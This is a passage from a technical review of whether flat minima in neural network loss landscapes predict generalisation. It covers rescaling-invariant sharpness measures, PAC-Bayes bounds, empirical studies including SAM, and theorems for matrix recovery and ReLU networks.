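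The objection refutes the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise worse than a flat one. It does not show that training ends at arbitrarily rescaled weights, and Dinh and colleagues accept that minima found by standard algorithms tend to be flatter when they generalise well. Training may also remove much of the ambiguity in scale. For linear networks with one weight per layer, Ginsburg proves that weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, makes the difference w₁² − w₂² shrink exponentially, and that the noise in stochastic gradient descent also reduces it under certain conditions. Two networks trained in the same way might then have comparable scales, but because those scales would depend on the training method, this would not justify comparing the sharpness of networks trained by different methods.

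### Measures that survive rescaling

Another reply is to change the definition of sharpness. Several measures take the same value at all rescaled copies of a network.

**Adaptive sharpness** measures each weight relative to its own size. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, replace the Hessian with diag(|w|) H diag(|w|), which multiplies the entry in row i and column j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight network this gives

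2 × [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

at every minimum with positive weights, so the top eigenvalue is always 4. For positive weights, adaptive curvature is ordinary curvature in the logarithms of the weights. A variant of SAM called ASAM uses the same idea and searches a neighbourhood that is wider for large weights.

Cheng and colleagues also define a finite-scale version. They add noise to each weight in proportion to its size, with a relative size such as 0.5, and divide the average increase in training loss by the square of that relative size. In the two-weight network, the result is 2.25 at every minimum. They use such large noise because it explains generalisation much better in their experiments than curvature at a point does.

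Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed **relative flatness** in 2021 as a measure for a single layer. For a layer with one output, relative flatness is the squared norm of the layer's weights times the trace of the Hessian for those weights. In the two-weight network, it is 2 for either layer at every minimum.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, give a reason to consider changes proportional to the weights. Suppose a layer with weight matrix W receives the signal h, and new data change this signal to h + ρAh for some matrix A. The layer's output is then W(h + ρAh) = (W + ρWA)h, the same as if the signal had stayed at h and the weights had changed by ρWA. A relative change in the data is thus equivalent to a relative change in the weights. This fixes one problem with the shifted-loss picture, because the shift now scales with the layer's weights.

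**Fisher-based sharpness** measures the curvature of the loss relative to how much the predicted probabilities change when the weights change. The Fisher information matrix G measures that change in the predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as tr(G⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian of the loss. A smooth invertible change of variables with derivative matrix J turns G into J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹ and, at a minimum, H into J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹. The factors of J cancel inside the trace, so any such change of variables, including rescaling, leaves the sharpness unchanged.

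Zhang and colleagues propose **Rényi sharpness**, which measures only how uneven a layer's curvatures are. They divide each eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian by the sum of the eigenvalues, which gives shares that add up to 1 like probabilities. The sharpness is the negative of the shares' Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread. In one version, this is the logarithm of the sum of the squared shares. Eigenvalues of 5 and 5 give −0.69, and eigenvalues of 8 and 0.1 give −0.02, so the second layer is sharper by this measure. Rescaling a layer multiplies all of its eigenvalues by the same number, so the shares and the sharpness don't change.

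The table compares these measures at two minima of the two-weight network.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 4 | 200 |
| Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Trace × squared norm of all weights | 8 | 20,000 |
| Adaptive sharpness, largest eigenvalue | 4 | 4 |
| Relative flatness of either layer | 2 | 2 |
| Fisher-based, leaving out the flat direction | 1 | 1 |
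| Rényi sharpness of either layer | 0 | 0 |

### What the new measures leave open

A measure that depends only on the function must be unchanged by rescaling, but that is not enough. Cheng and colleagues point out that rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function. Another is to split a hidden unit's contribution among several units. In a wider version of the two-weight network, with k hidden units, the prediction is (u₁v₁ + … + u_kv_k)x. One unit can produce the whole prediction, with u₁ = v₁ = 1 and all other weights zero, or all k units can contribute equally, with uᵢvᵢ = 1/k. The function is the same in both cases, but the adaptive sharpness is 4 in the first and 4/k in the second, which is 0.04 with 100 units.

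In linear regression with a single output, relative flatness ranks solutions by their norm alone, like the measure of Zou and colleagues, so it gives no new information.

A more basic difficulty with the Fisher-based measure is that it uses the inverse of G, which doesn't exist if some change of weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Rescaling creates such changes, as Dinh and colleagues had already noted. Ahmed and colleagues assume that G is invertible. In their experiments they keep only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to each entry, and they acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant.

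The measure can also fail to distinguish minima. In least squares with Gaussian noise of known variance, H is proportional to G at every solution, so tr(G⁻¹H) is a constant times the number of weights. The table shows the same problem. With squared error as the negative log-likelihood, H and G are equal, and the value 1 is just the number of directions in which the function can change. The measure can distinguish minima where H and G differ because the model's probabilities do not match the labels.

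Rényi sharpness ignores the overall size of the curvature, so a layer with Hessian eigenvalues of 500 and 500 is as flat as one with 5 and 5. In the PAC-Bayes bound, by contrast, the sum of the eigenvalues determines how much the noise raises the loss. The invariance to rescaling also holds only for one layer at a time, and only approximately for activation functions such as GELU, which many transformers use.

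### Bounds that weigh sharpness with norm

Always combining ordinary sharpness with the distance from the prior, as in the PAC-Bayes bound, does not by itself remove the rescaling problem. In the two-weight network with w₀ = 0, the trace is 2‖w‖², so the product in the bound is 2‖w‖⁴. This is 8 at (1, 1) and about 20,000 at (10, 0.1).

The bound holds at both points, but it is much looser at the second because we add equal noise to both weights. At (10, 0.1), noise 100 times larger on the first weight than on the second would raise the loss no more than equal noise does at (1, 1). Rescaling the prior in the same way would also leave the divergence unchanged, but we have to fix the prior before training, so we cannot rescale it to match the trained weights.

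We can do the opposite and rescale the trained network to (1, 1) before adding the noise. This leaves the function unchanged and gives the best guarantee available among the rescaled copies. Similarly, Neyshabur and colleagues describe the path norm, an older measure of network size, as the smallest product of layer norms that any rescaling of the hidden units can reach.

Adding noise in proportion to each weight avoids the rescaling step but changes the distance term. If the noise in weight wᵢ has standard deviation a|wᵢ|, each non-zero weight contributes 1/(2a²) in the formula of Neyshabur and colleagues. The term is then proportional to the number of non-zero weights and no longer measures how far training moved them. With a = 0.5 and a million non-zero weights, it is 2 million, far too large for a useful guarantee from 50,000 examples. The formula also lets the spread of the prior depend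 on the trained weights, which would be invalid in a strict proof.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) argue in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* that combining sharpness with norm makes the measure more robust, because simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other. This trade-off holds only for some values of the rescaling factor. If we multiply one layer by a and divide the next by a, the squared norm and the trace both have the form Pa² + Q/a², with different values of P and Q, so each has a single lowest point. Between the two lowest points, one quantity rises as the other falls, but both rise as a moves further outside that interval. In the two-weight network the lowest points coincide, so there is no trade-off.

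Lintilhac and Shaikh's main contribution is a way to use the bound without knowing the trained weights. They study small transformers that learn functions of T bits. Each function is a sum of ω terms, and each term depends on whether the number of ones among D chosen bits is even.

1. They write down the weights of a transformer that computes such a function exactly.
2. They calculate its norm and sharpness. The trace of its Hessian grows at most in proportion to ωD³.
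3. They assume that training finds weights that fit the training data, with a norm and an average sharpness under noise no greater than those of the hand-built network.
4. The PAC-Bayes bound for the hand-built values then also covers the trained network.

The third step is an assumption about the learner. Lintilhac and Shaikh say that even training with penalties on both norm and sharpness does not guarantee it, since a learner could accept more of one to get less of the other. Their experiments support the assumption for small cases, where the trained networks had norms and sharpness roughly a hundred times lower than the hand-built ones.

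The bound is useful only when combined with measurement. It depends on how much the Hessian changes when noise moves the weights, and the purely mathematical estimate of this change is very loose. With that estimate, for D = 2, ω = 10 and T = 20, the bound needs about 2 billion training examples to be informative. When Lintilhac and Shaikh replace the estimate with a measurement on the hand-built network, 8,192 examples are enough.

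## What measurements in neural networks show

The bounds in the previous section guarantee that some flat networks do well on new data, but they don't show whether flat networks usually do better than sharp ones. To find out, researchers train many networks and measure both sharpness and test error. Their experiments bear on three separate claims:

- Networks at flatter minima have lower test error.
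- Training methods that seek flat minima, such as SAM, lower test error.
- Those methods lower test error because the minima they reach are flatter.

A training method can work even if the quantity it reduces predicts test error poorly. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, which penalises the squared weights. It often improves a network, but because of rescaling, the size of the weights does not reliably rank networks by test error. Similarly, good results with SAM do not prove that sharpness predicts test error.

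Most of the experiments use image classification, where test error is either the share of misclassified images or the average cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy loss for an image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

### Early results

Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived interest in flat minima in 2016 by comparing batch sizes, the number of training examples used in each gradient step. Larger batches tended to give sharper minima and higher generalisation error, as Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recount in *EFlat-LoRA*.

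In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. They scored each measure with a version of Kendall's rank correlation, which averages +1 for each pair of networks that the measure puts in the right order and −1 for each pair in the wrong order. A score of 0.4 means that about 70% of pairs are in the right order. Measures based on sharpness did better than those based on weight norms, margins or the course of training. According to Cheng and colleagues, two measures that combined sharpness with the weight norm scored 0.360 and 0.398, and removing the norm made little difference.

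In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlated only weakly with generalisation in modern architectures, and sometimes negatively. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of networks, since Jiang's comparisons included networks of different width and depth, whereas Andriushchenko's stayed within one architecture.

### Settings that change sharpness and accuracy together

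Differences between networks can create a correlation that has little to do with flatness. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give an example from nine language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They measured flatness by the Fisher trace, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a word sampled from the model. At a well-fitted minimum, this equals the trace of the Hessian.

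Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the trace per parameter and the quality of the answers was −0.90, so flatter models tended to give better answers. But larger models were also flatter, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between size and trace. Adjusting for size weakened the correlation between trace and quality to about −0.15.

Training settings cause the same problem within a single architecture:

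- **Batch size and learning rate.** Small batches and high learning rates make each step noisier. According to *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), noisy training tends to find wide basins, while less noisy training finds deeper ones with lower loss. These settings also determine how well the network fits the data in the time available.
- **Weight decay.** It shrinks the weights, which changes any measure that depends on their scale, and it also changes which function the network learns.
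- **Data augmentation.** Training on randomly cropped or rotated copies of the images gives the network more to learn from. It also makes the original images harder to fit closely, which affects the curvature measured on them.

A correlation across networks with different settings mixes all these effects. Comparing networks that start from the same random weights and differ in only one setting removes some of the ambiguity, but that setting may still affect accuracy other than through flatness.

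### The scale and choice of the measure

Cheng and colleagues asked whether sharpness predicts generalisation better when paired with a measure of complexity. They compared two networks only when one was lower on both measures, and counted a contradiction if that network had the larger generalisation gap in loss. Random guessing would produce contradictions in 50% of comparisons.

The table shows their results for adaptive sharpness. The tiny-perturbation columns use the trace of the adaptive Hessian, and the large-perturbation columns use random changes to each weight, with a typical size of half that weight. "Function norm" is the size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average score across classes.

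| Networks | Weight norm, tiny perturbations | Weight norm, large perturbations | Function norm, tiny perturbations | Function norm, large perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18, no batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, no batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
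| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Curvature at a point sometimes predicted generalisation no better than guessing, while the loss increase under large perturbations often predicted it well. The usual theory relies on the Hessian, so it describes only small perturbations. Using the Hessian's largest eigenvalue instead of its trace usually made much less difference than changing the size of the perturbations.

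The low rates with the function norm are harder to attribute to sharpness, since they were often low even with tiny perturbations. A network with large output scores makes very confident predictions, so each mistake on new data adds a lot to its cross-entropy loss. The function norm may therefore predict the gap in loss well without sharpness. The rates also leave out every pair in which one network was sharper and the other more complex.

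Zhang and colleagues report that Rényi sharpness, which measures how unevenly curvature is spread within a layer, correlates strongly with the generalisation gap. They trained ResNets and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and ResNets on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, varying the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. In their comparisons, Rényi sharpness had a higher Kendall correlation with the gap than the Hessian trace, the weight norm, a PAC-Bayes measure or the sharpness used in SAM.

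The main weakness is that Rényi entropy has an adjustable order, and Zhang and colleagues plotted the order with the highest correlation. Choosing the best of several correlations makes a measure look better than it would on new networks. The other measures had some of the same advantage, since 13 radii were tried for SAM's sharpness. Zhang and colleagues also propose choosing the order from the shape of the Hessian's spectrum, and this rule agreed with the best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A stronger test would use this rule to set the order, then measure the correlation on networks not used to develop the rule.

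### Better networks at sharper minima

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared ResNet, VGG and vision transformer networks trained with and without regularisation. They used ten random seeds for each setting. Networks with the same seed started from the same weights and received the data in the same order.

The experiments used three measures of sharpness. The Fisher–Rao norm reflects how fast the loss changes when all weights grow by the same percentage. Relative flatness combines the norm and curvature of the last layer, and despite its name, higher values mean a sharper minimum. The third measure is the average change in loss after tiny random moves of the weights. The table gives the first two for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Each training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap between the two.

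| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The unregularised baseline was the flattest and had the lowest test accuracy. The best networks were more than a hundred times sharper on both measures. They also did better on corrupted images, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Mason-Williams and colleagues found broadly the same pattern for VGG and vision transformer networks, and at other batch sizes and learning rates.

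These results are strong evidence against using sharpness to compare networks trained in different ways. They are weaker evidence that sharpness itself is harmless, because cross-entropy loss makes very confident networks look flat. With two classes, an example whose correct class has probability p adds −ln p to the loss, and the second derivative with respect to the output score is p(1 − p). It is about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999 and about 300 times larger, 0.029, at p = 0.97.

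A network's loss can become flatter just because its predictions become more confident. Take a one-layer classifier with an output score of 3 for the correct class, which corresponds to p = 0.95. Doubling all the weights raises the score to 6 and divides the curvature by 18. Relative flatness, a measure that is lower when the loss is flatter, falls by a factor of 4.6, although it is designed to ignore rescaling between layers. The predicted classes don't change, so the error rate on new data doesn't either.

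The baseline networks had a training loss of about 0.0001, so this effect probably explains part of their low sharpness. Augmentation stops networks from fitting the original images so closely. The difference in fit is larger on TinyImageNet, where the reported gaps imply a training accuracy of about 100% for the baseline and 71% with augmentation. The claim about flat minima concerns networks that fit the training data equally well, so comparing the curvature of these networks does not test it.

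The SAM result on CIFAR-10 is more informative because SAM and baseline networks both reached 100% training accuracy. SAM raised test accuracy by seven points and increased sharpness on all three measures. But equal training accuracy does not guarantee equal training loss, so confidence may explain some of this difference too.

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of points, varying the gap between the rings. All the networks classified every new point correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Sharpness can therefore reflect how finely a network must separate the classes.

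They also found that trends in pooled data can differ from the trends within each group (Simpson's paradox). Flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps among unregularised networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

### More training data

Training on more data gives another example of better networks at sharper minima. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data and compared them on the training loss of a small data set. If one network learns from 60 images of handwritten digits and another from 60,000, both fit the 60 images, so both are near minima of the same small-sample loss and the flatness of those minima can be compared.

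They measured flatness by basin volume:

1. Start at the trained weights and choose a random direction, scaled to the size of the weights in each part of the network.
2. Move in a straight line until the training loss reaches 0.1, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for 500 directions.
4. Average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights, to estimate the volume up to a constant.

The network trained on the small data set had a larger basin but much lower test accuracy than the one trained on the large data set. A simple network reached 97.7% test accuracy when trained on all 60,000 digits and 67.5% when trained on 60 of them. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 75.5% with the large data set and 23.0% with the small one.

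In linear regression, by contrast, every solution that fits the 60 examples has the same curvature, so this comparison would show no difference. In networks, part of the difference may come from the starting loss. A network trained directly on the 60 images probably starts with a lower loss on them, so its weights can move further before the loss reaches 0.1. However, the results were similar at other thresholds.

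Fan and colleagues use basin volume to explain why training on a small data set does not find the better minimum. If training tends to end in large basins, it will rarely find a small one, even one that contains a better network. Adding data shrinks the basins of networks that fit only the small sample, often until they disappear. The basin that remains was relatively small before.

On image data, the largest distance r fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. For a simple network on handwritten digits the exponent was −0.18, so a thousand times more data cut the distance to about 28% of its original value. On CIFAR-10 the exponent was −0.34, and the same increase cut the distance to about 10%. The pattern did not hold for modular arithmetic or for a small artificial classification problem, where training sometimes found a network that did not have the largest basin.

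Most sharp minima are still poor. When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to the training set, the resulting networks had smaller basins and made worse predictions. The basins shrank noticeably even when the mislabelled images numbered only 3% of the original data.

Whether flatness and accuracy rise together therefore depends on what differs between the networks, as the table shows.

| Change in training | Flatness | Test accuracy | Study |
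|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches | Larger basins | Higher | Fan and colleagues |
| SAM | Larger basins | Slightly higher | Fan and colleagues |
| More correctly labelled data | Smaller basins | Much higher | Fan and colleagues |
| Added wrong labels | Smaller basins | Lower | Fan and colleagues |
| Ten times longer training, modular arithmetic | Smaller basins | Much higher | Fan and colleagues |
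| SAM, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Sharper on all three measures | Higher | Mason-Williams and colleagues |
| Augmentation, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Sharper on all three measures | Much higher | Mason-Williams and colleagues |

The modular arithmetic row is a case of grokking, in which a network fits the training data early and only much later learns to predict new cases. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, but the basin shrank steadily and test accuracy rose sharply. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network is simple as an algorithm, even though its weights need high precision. If so, flatness does not reliably indicate simplicity, and simplicity was the original reason for preferring flat minima.

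### Fine-tuned language models

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that most studies of sharpness use networks with about 10 million parameters, so how sharpness relates to performance in large language models is still an open question. O'Neill and colleagues provide some of the best evidence so far, from 224 fine-tuning runs on two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

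They trained each model on four commercial tasks with various learning rates and batch sizes. Some runs updated all the weights, and others used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Another language model graded most of the answers by criteria set for each task. They then tested whether flatness ranked the runs better than the loss on held-out data did.

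Within each of the four combinations of model and training method, runs with lower held-out loss tended to give better answers, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. The Fisher trace, a measure of sharpness, was more weakly correlated with answer quality in all four groups, and in one of them sharper runs tended to give slightly better answers.

Comparing only pairs of runs with nearly equal loss gave flatness a little more support. The flatter run scored better in 57% to 77% of these pairs, depending on the group. The highest figure is 17 of 22 pairs, and a result at least that high would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But because it is the highest of four groups, it is weaker evidence than that probability suggests.

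Flatness was more useful for predicting whether a model kept its general abilities. O'Neill and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned models, one for each combination of four tasks and two optimisers (Muon and the more common AdamW), using IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The rank correlation with the IFEval score was −0.71 for the Fisher trace and −0.36 for loss. On all four tasks, Muon gave a flatter model with a higher IFEval score than AdamW did.

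Eight models is a small sample, and the two optimisers may produce models that differ in more than flatness. The result still fits the shifted-loss picture of the previous section, which works best when the change in the loss is unrelated to the training sample. General instructions differ more from the training data than held-out examples of the same task do. In a separate experiment that varied the length of training, flatter models again kept slightly more general ability, but sharper ones did better on the task itself.

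### Whether sharpness-aware training lowers test error

The evidence that SAM and its variants improve accuracy is much more consistent than the evidence on correlations. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with several sharpness-aware methods, averaging five runs for each. The last column shows results for their own method, which is based on Rényi sharpness.

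| Network and data | SGD | SAM | ASAM | Rényi version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.68% | 93.44% | 93.62% | 93.69% |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 72.60% | 74.86% | 75.20% | 75.71% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.47% | 83.55% | 83.56% | 83.67% |
| ResNet50, TinyImageNet | 59.62% | 60.70% | 62.56% | 63.33% |

Training WideResNet with SAM led to about 11% fewer errors than training it with SGD, but SAM needs more computation for the same number of passes through the data.

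Deng and colleagues adapted SAM to LoRA. Perturbing both of LoRA's small matrices at once distorts the search for the highest nearby loss, so they compute a perturbation of the full weights and apply it through only one matrix. A faster version reuses earlier perturbations and takes about 10% to 20% longer than ordinary LoRA, instead of twice as long.

On eight language tasks with the model RoBERTa-large, this more efficient version averaged 89.4, compared with 88.4 for LoRA and 88.9 for training all the weights. With few training examples, it scored 82.3, compared with 80.0 for LoRA. The LoRA scores came from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gain.

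The radius of the perturbation needs tuning for each task. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images, a radius of 0.2 raised accuracy on science questions from 90.1% to 91.6%, but the other three radii gave slightly lower accuracy than LoRA. On a second set of questions, the best radius was 0.05. Selecting the best of four radii overstates the improvement a user should expect from a radius fixed in advance.

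Too large a radius can reduce test accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a radius of 0.25 raised ResNet18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.0% to 83.5%, but a radius of 0.5 lowered it to 62.9%.

### Whether flatness is the reason

Higher accuracy with SAM does not show how SAM works. Deng and colleagues present their gains as evidence that sharpness is closely related to generalisation in LoRA, but their results tables do not include measurements of sharpness. To save time, the Rényi method of Zhang and colleagues replaces the Hessian with the squared average gradient, which is zero at an exact minimum however sharp that minimum is. Its accuracy therefore also shows little about the effect of reducing Rényi sharpness.

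Studies that measure sharpness have found different effects of SAM. Fan and colleagues found larger basins after SAM, while Mason-Williams and colleagues usually found sharper minima on CIFAR data. The scale of measurement may account for the difference. Fan and colleagues move the weights until the loss reaches 0.1, which can be a long way. Mason-Williams and colleagues use random moves only a two-hundredth of the radius ρ that SAM uses, and their other two measures depend on derivatives at a single point. SAM could lower the loss some distance from the minimum while increasing the curvature at the minimum itself.

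Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM can improve test accuracy without making a network flatter. With a radius of 0.0025, SAM gave a slightly flatter network than the baseline on all three measures and raised test accuracy from 72.0% to 73.3%. With a radius of 0.05, the network was sharper than the baseline but reached 79.4%. They say that the causal relationship between training method, learned function and sharpness remains unresolved.

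Changing how many examples SAM uses to find the uphill direction tests the mechanism more directly. SAM is supposed to reduce the highest loss near the current weights, so using all the training data for this step should work best. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* that this version gives little or no improvement. SAM works better when each uphill step uses a small group of m examples, and the gain grows as m shrinks.

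They trace this to gradient noise. The argument is simplest for a version of SAM that moves uphill by ρg, without dividing by the length of the gradient g.

1. As in the previous section, the uphill step in effect adds a penalty on steepness to the loss. For a group of m examples, this penalty is approximately (ρ/2)‖g‖².
2. Averaged over random groups, ‖g‖² equals ‖∇L‖² + tr(C)/m, where L is the full training loss and C is the covariance of the gradient across single examples.
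3. Training therefore approximately minimises L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + ρ tr(C)/(2m).

The term ‖∇L‖² is zero at every minimum, so only the tr(C) term can differ between minima. That term grows as m shrinks, and cutting m from 128 to 16 makes it eight times larger. If the uphill step uses all the training data, the tr(C) term disappears, which would explain why that version barely helps.

In an experiment that started from a known bad minimum, runs with smaller groups reduced the gradient noise more and left the minimum faster, as the formula predicts.

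Flatness still has a role in this account. Luo and colleagues argue that C approximately equals the Hessian near a minimum of the cross-entropy loss, so reducing gradient noise also reduces curvature. But the approximation is poor for networks that fit their training data closely. For a two-class example with probability p on the correct class, the squared gradient with respect to the output score is (1 − p)², while the curvature is p(1 − p). At p = 0.99 these are 0.0001 and 0.0099, so the gradient noise is about one hundredth of the curvature.

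Penalising gradient noise has a different effect from penalising curvature, especially on examples that the network fits poorly. The squared gradient and the curvature are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.1 they are 0.81 and 0.09. SAM with small groups may help mainly by changing how the network treats poorly fitted examples, with flatness as a side effect. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to reduce curvature and gradient noise independently and compare the test errors.

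## Where flatness provably predicts generalisation, and where it provably does not

It is hard to separate flatness from everything else that changes with the training method in large networks, but in small models one can prove which solutions are flattest and how well they predict. The theorems suggest that flat minima generalise when low curvature over the weights forces the fitted function to be simple in a sense that suits the problem. Whether low curvature does this depends on how the model's weights determine its function.

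One formula explains much of this. Suppose a model fits its N training examples exactly and the training loss is the average squared error. The trace of the Hessian is then

(2/N) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the prediction for example i with respect to the weights. In linear regression this gradient is xᵢ whatever the weights are, so all interpolating solutions are equally flat. When the prediction contains products of weights, the gradient depends on the weights, and some exact fits are flatter than others.

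### Low-rank matrix recovery

Suppose we want to recover a d₁ × d₂ matrix M from N measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. With fewer measurements than entries, many matrices fit. In *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) study the case where M has low rank r. They write the unknown matrix as a product LRᵀ, where L and R can have r or more columns, so the model can also produce matrices of much higher rank. They define flat solutions as the exact fits with the lowest Hessian trace, after adjusting the trace for unequal d₁ and d₂.

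In this example, a 2 × 2 matrix has three entries known to be 1 and a fourth, t, that is missing. The loss is the sum of squared errors on the known entries. The table shows the curvature of the loss when the weights are the four entries themselves, and the lowest curvature possible when the weights are factors L and R of the matrix.

| Missing entry t | Rank | Trace over the entries | Lowest trace over the factors |
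|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 16 |

Fitting the matrix's entries directly is linear regression, and the curvature is the same for every value of t. When the matrix is fitted as a product of factors, the flattest fit has t = 1, which gives the only fit of rank 1.

When a matrix X is written as a product of factors L and R, the curvature depends on the solution, because the gradient with respect to each factor contains the other. For exact fits, the trace of the Hessian is therefore a weighted sum of the squared entries of L and R. The smallest value of ½(‖L‖² + ‖R‖²) among all factors with product X is the nuclear norm of X. Ding and colleagues show that the flattest solutions minimise the nuclear norm of D₁XD₂, where D₁ and D₂ depend only on the measurements. Since the nuclear norm is the usual substitute for rank, flatness favours low-rank matrices.

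With Gaussian measurements, D₁ and D₂ are close to the identity matrix. Every flat solution then recovers M exactly, with high probability, if N is at least a constant times r(d₁ + d₂). For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2, r(d₁ + d₂) is 400, while the matrix has 10,000 entries. Flat solutions only nearly minimise the nuclear norm, but in simulations they recovered M about as often as exact minimisers did. When each measurement is a single entry of M, as in the example, Ding and colleagues prove approximate recovery and find exact recovery in simulations.

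The result extends to a neural network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, because its predictions depend on the weights only through a matrix that plays the role of M. If another such network with r hidden units generated the labels, the flattest fit has zero test error once N exceeds a constant times rd, where d is the number of inputs.

Flatness predicts generalisation here because M has low rank. A different parametrisation would favour a different kind of simplicity. Ding and colleagues argue that adding layers may harm flat solutions, using a linear model in which each coefficient β is a product of k weights. If the features have equal variance, each coefficient adds about k|β|^(2−2/k) to the lowest possible trace. At k = 1 this is a constant, as in ordinary linear regression. At k = 2 it is proportional to |β|, which favours solutions with many zero coefficients. As k grows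 it approaches a multiple of β², the ridge penalty, which favours many small coefficients. Two layers are therefore better than ten when most of the true coefficients are zero.

### ReLU networks with one input

A ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single input computes a piecewise linear function. Each hidden unit adds a kink, where the slope changes by the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these functions can be flat minima of the squared loss when the labels are noisy.

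Flatness is measured here by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, because it determines where gradient descent can settle. Near a minimum with curvature λ in some direction, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, the distance grows at every step. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can therefore stay only at minima whose largest curvature is at most 20.

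The theorem limits the total change of slope along the line, counting kinks most heavily in the middle of the data. This total is at most 1/η − ½ plus a term that depends on the noise and the error of the fit. The bound holds because each of a unit's two weights appears in the other's gradient. Rescaling can shrink one weight only by enlarging the other, so a big kink produces high curvature either way.

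This rules out fitting noise. Suppose 100 inputs lie evenly between −1 and 1 and the label noise has standard deviation 0.5. If straight segments join all the labelled points, the noise alone makes the slope change by a total of about 4,700. With 200 inputs the total is about 19,000, because there are twice as many kinks and each is twice as sharp. Qiao and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot settle on an exact fit to noisy labels unless the step size η shrinks like 1/N², however many hidden units there are.

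If the fit also has a training loss below the noise variance, its squared distance from the true function falls nearly as fast as N^(−4/5) inside the range of the data. Ten times more data cuts the error to about 16% of its previous value. This rate is close to the best possible for functions with a limited total change of slope, and faster than any kernel ridge regression can achieve. The theorem assumes that training reaches such a fit, as it did in the experiments.

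The step size η acts much like the regularisation strength α in ridge regression. In the experiments of Qiao and colleagues, test error followed the usual U shape as η increased. Steps that are too small allow lines that follow the noise, and steps that are too large leave only lines too straight to match the truth.

### The same networks with many inputs

A kink near the edge of the data affects few training points, so it adds little curvature. With one input variable there are only two edges, which Qiao and colleagues could leave out, but with many variables most of the data lie near an edge.

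Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Each hidden unit is active on one side of a plane. If the plane lies at distance t from the centre, flatness limits the unit's size with a weight of about (1 − t)^(d+2), and the limit is weaker when the weight is smaller. At t = 0.5, the weight is 0.125 in one dimension and 0.0002 in ten. A unit active on the side of this plane away from the centre is active on 25% of the inputs in one dimension and on 4% in ten.

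They use such units to build functions that are flat but hard to learn:

1. Cover the surface of the ball with small caps that do not overlap. The number of caps that fit grows exponentially with d.
2. Give each cap one hidden unit that is active only there, and let it rise to a fixed height.
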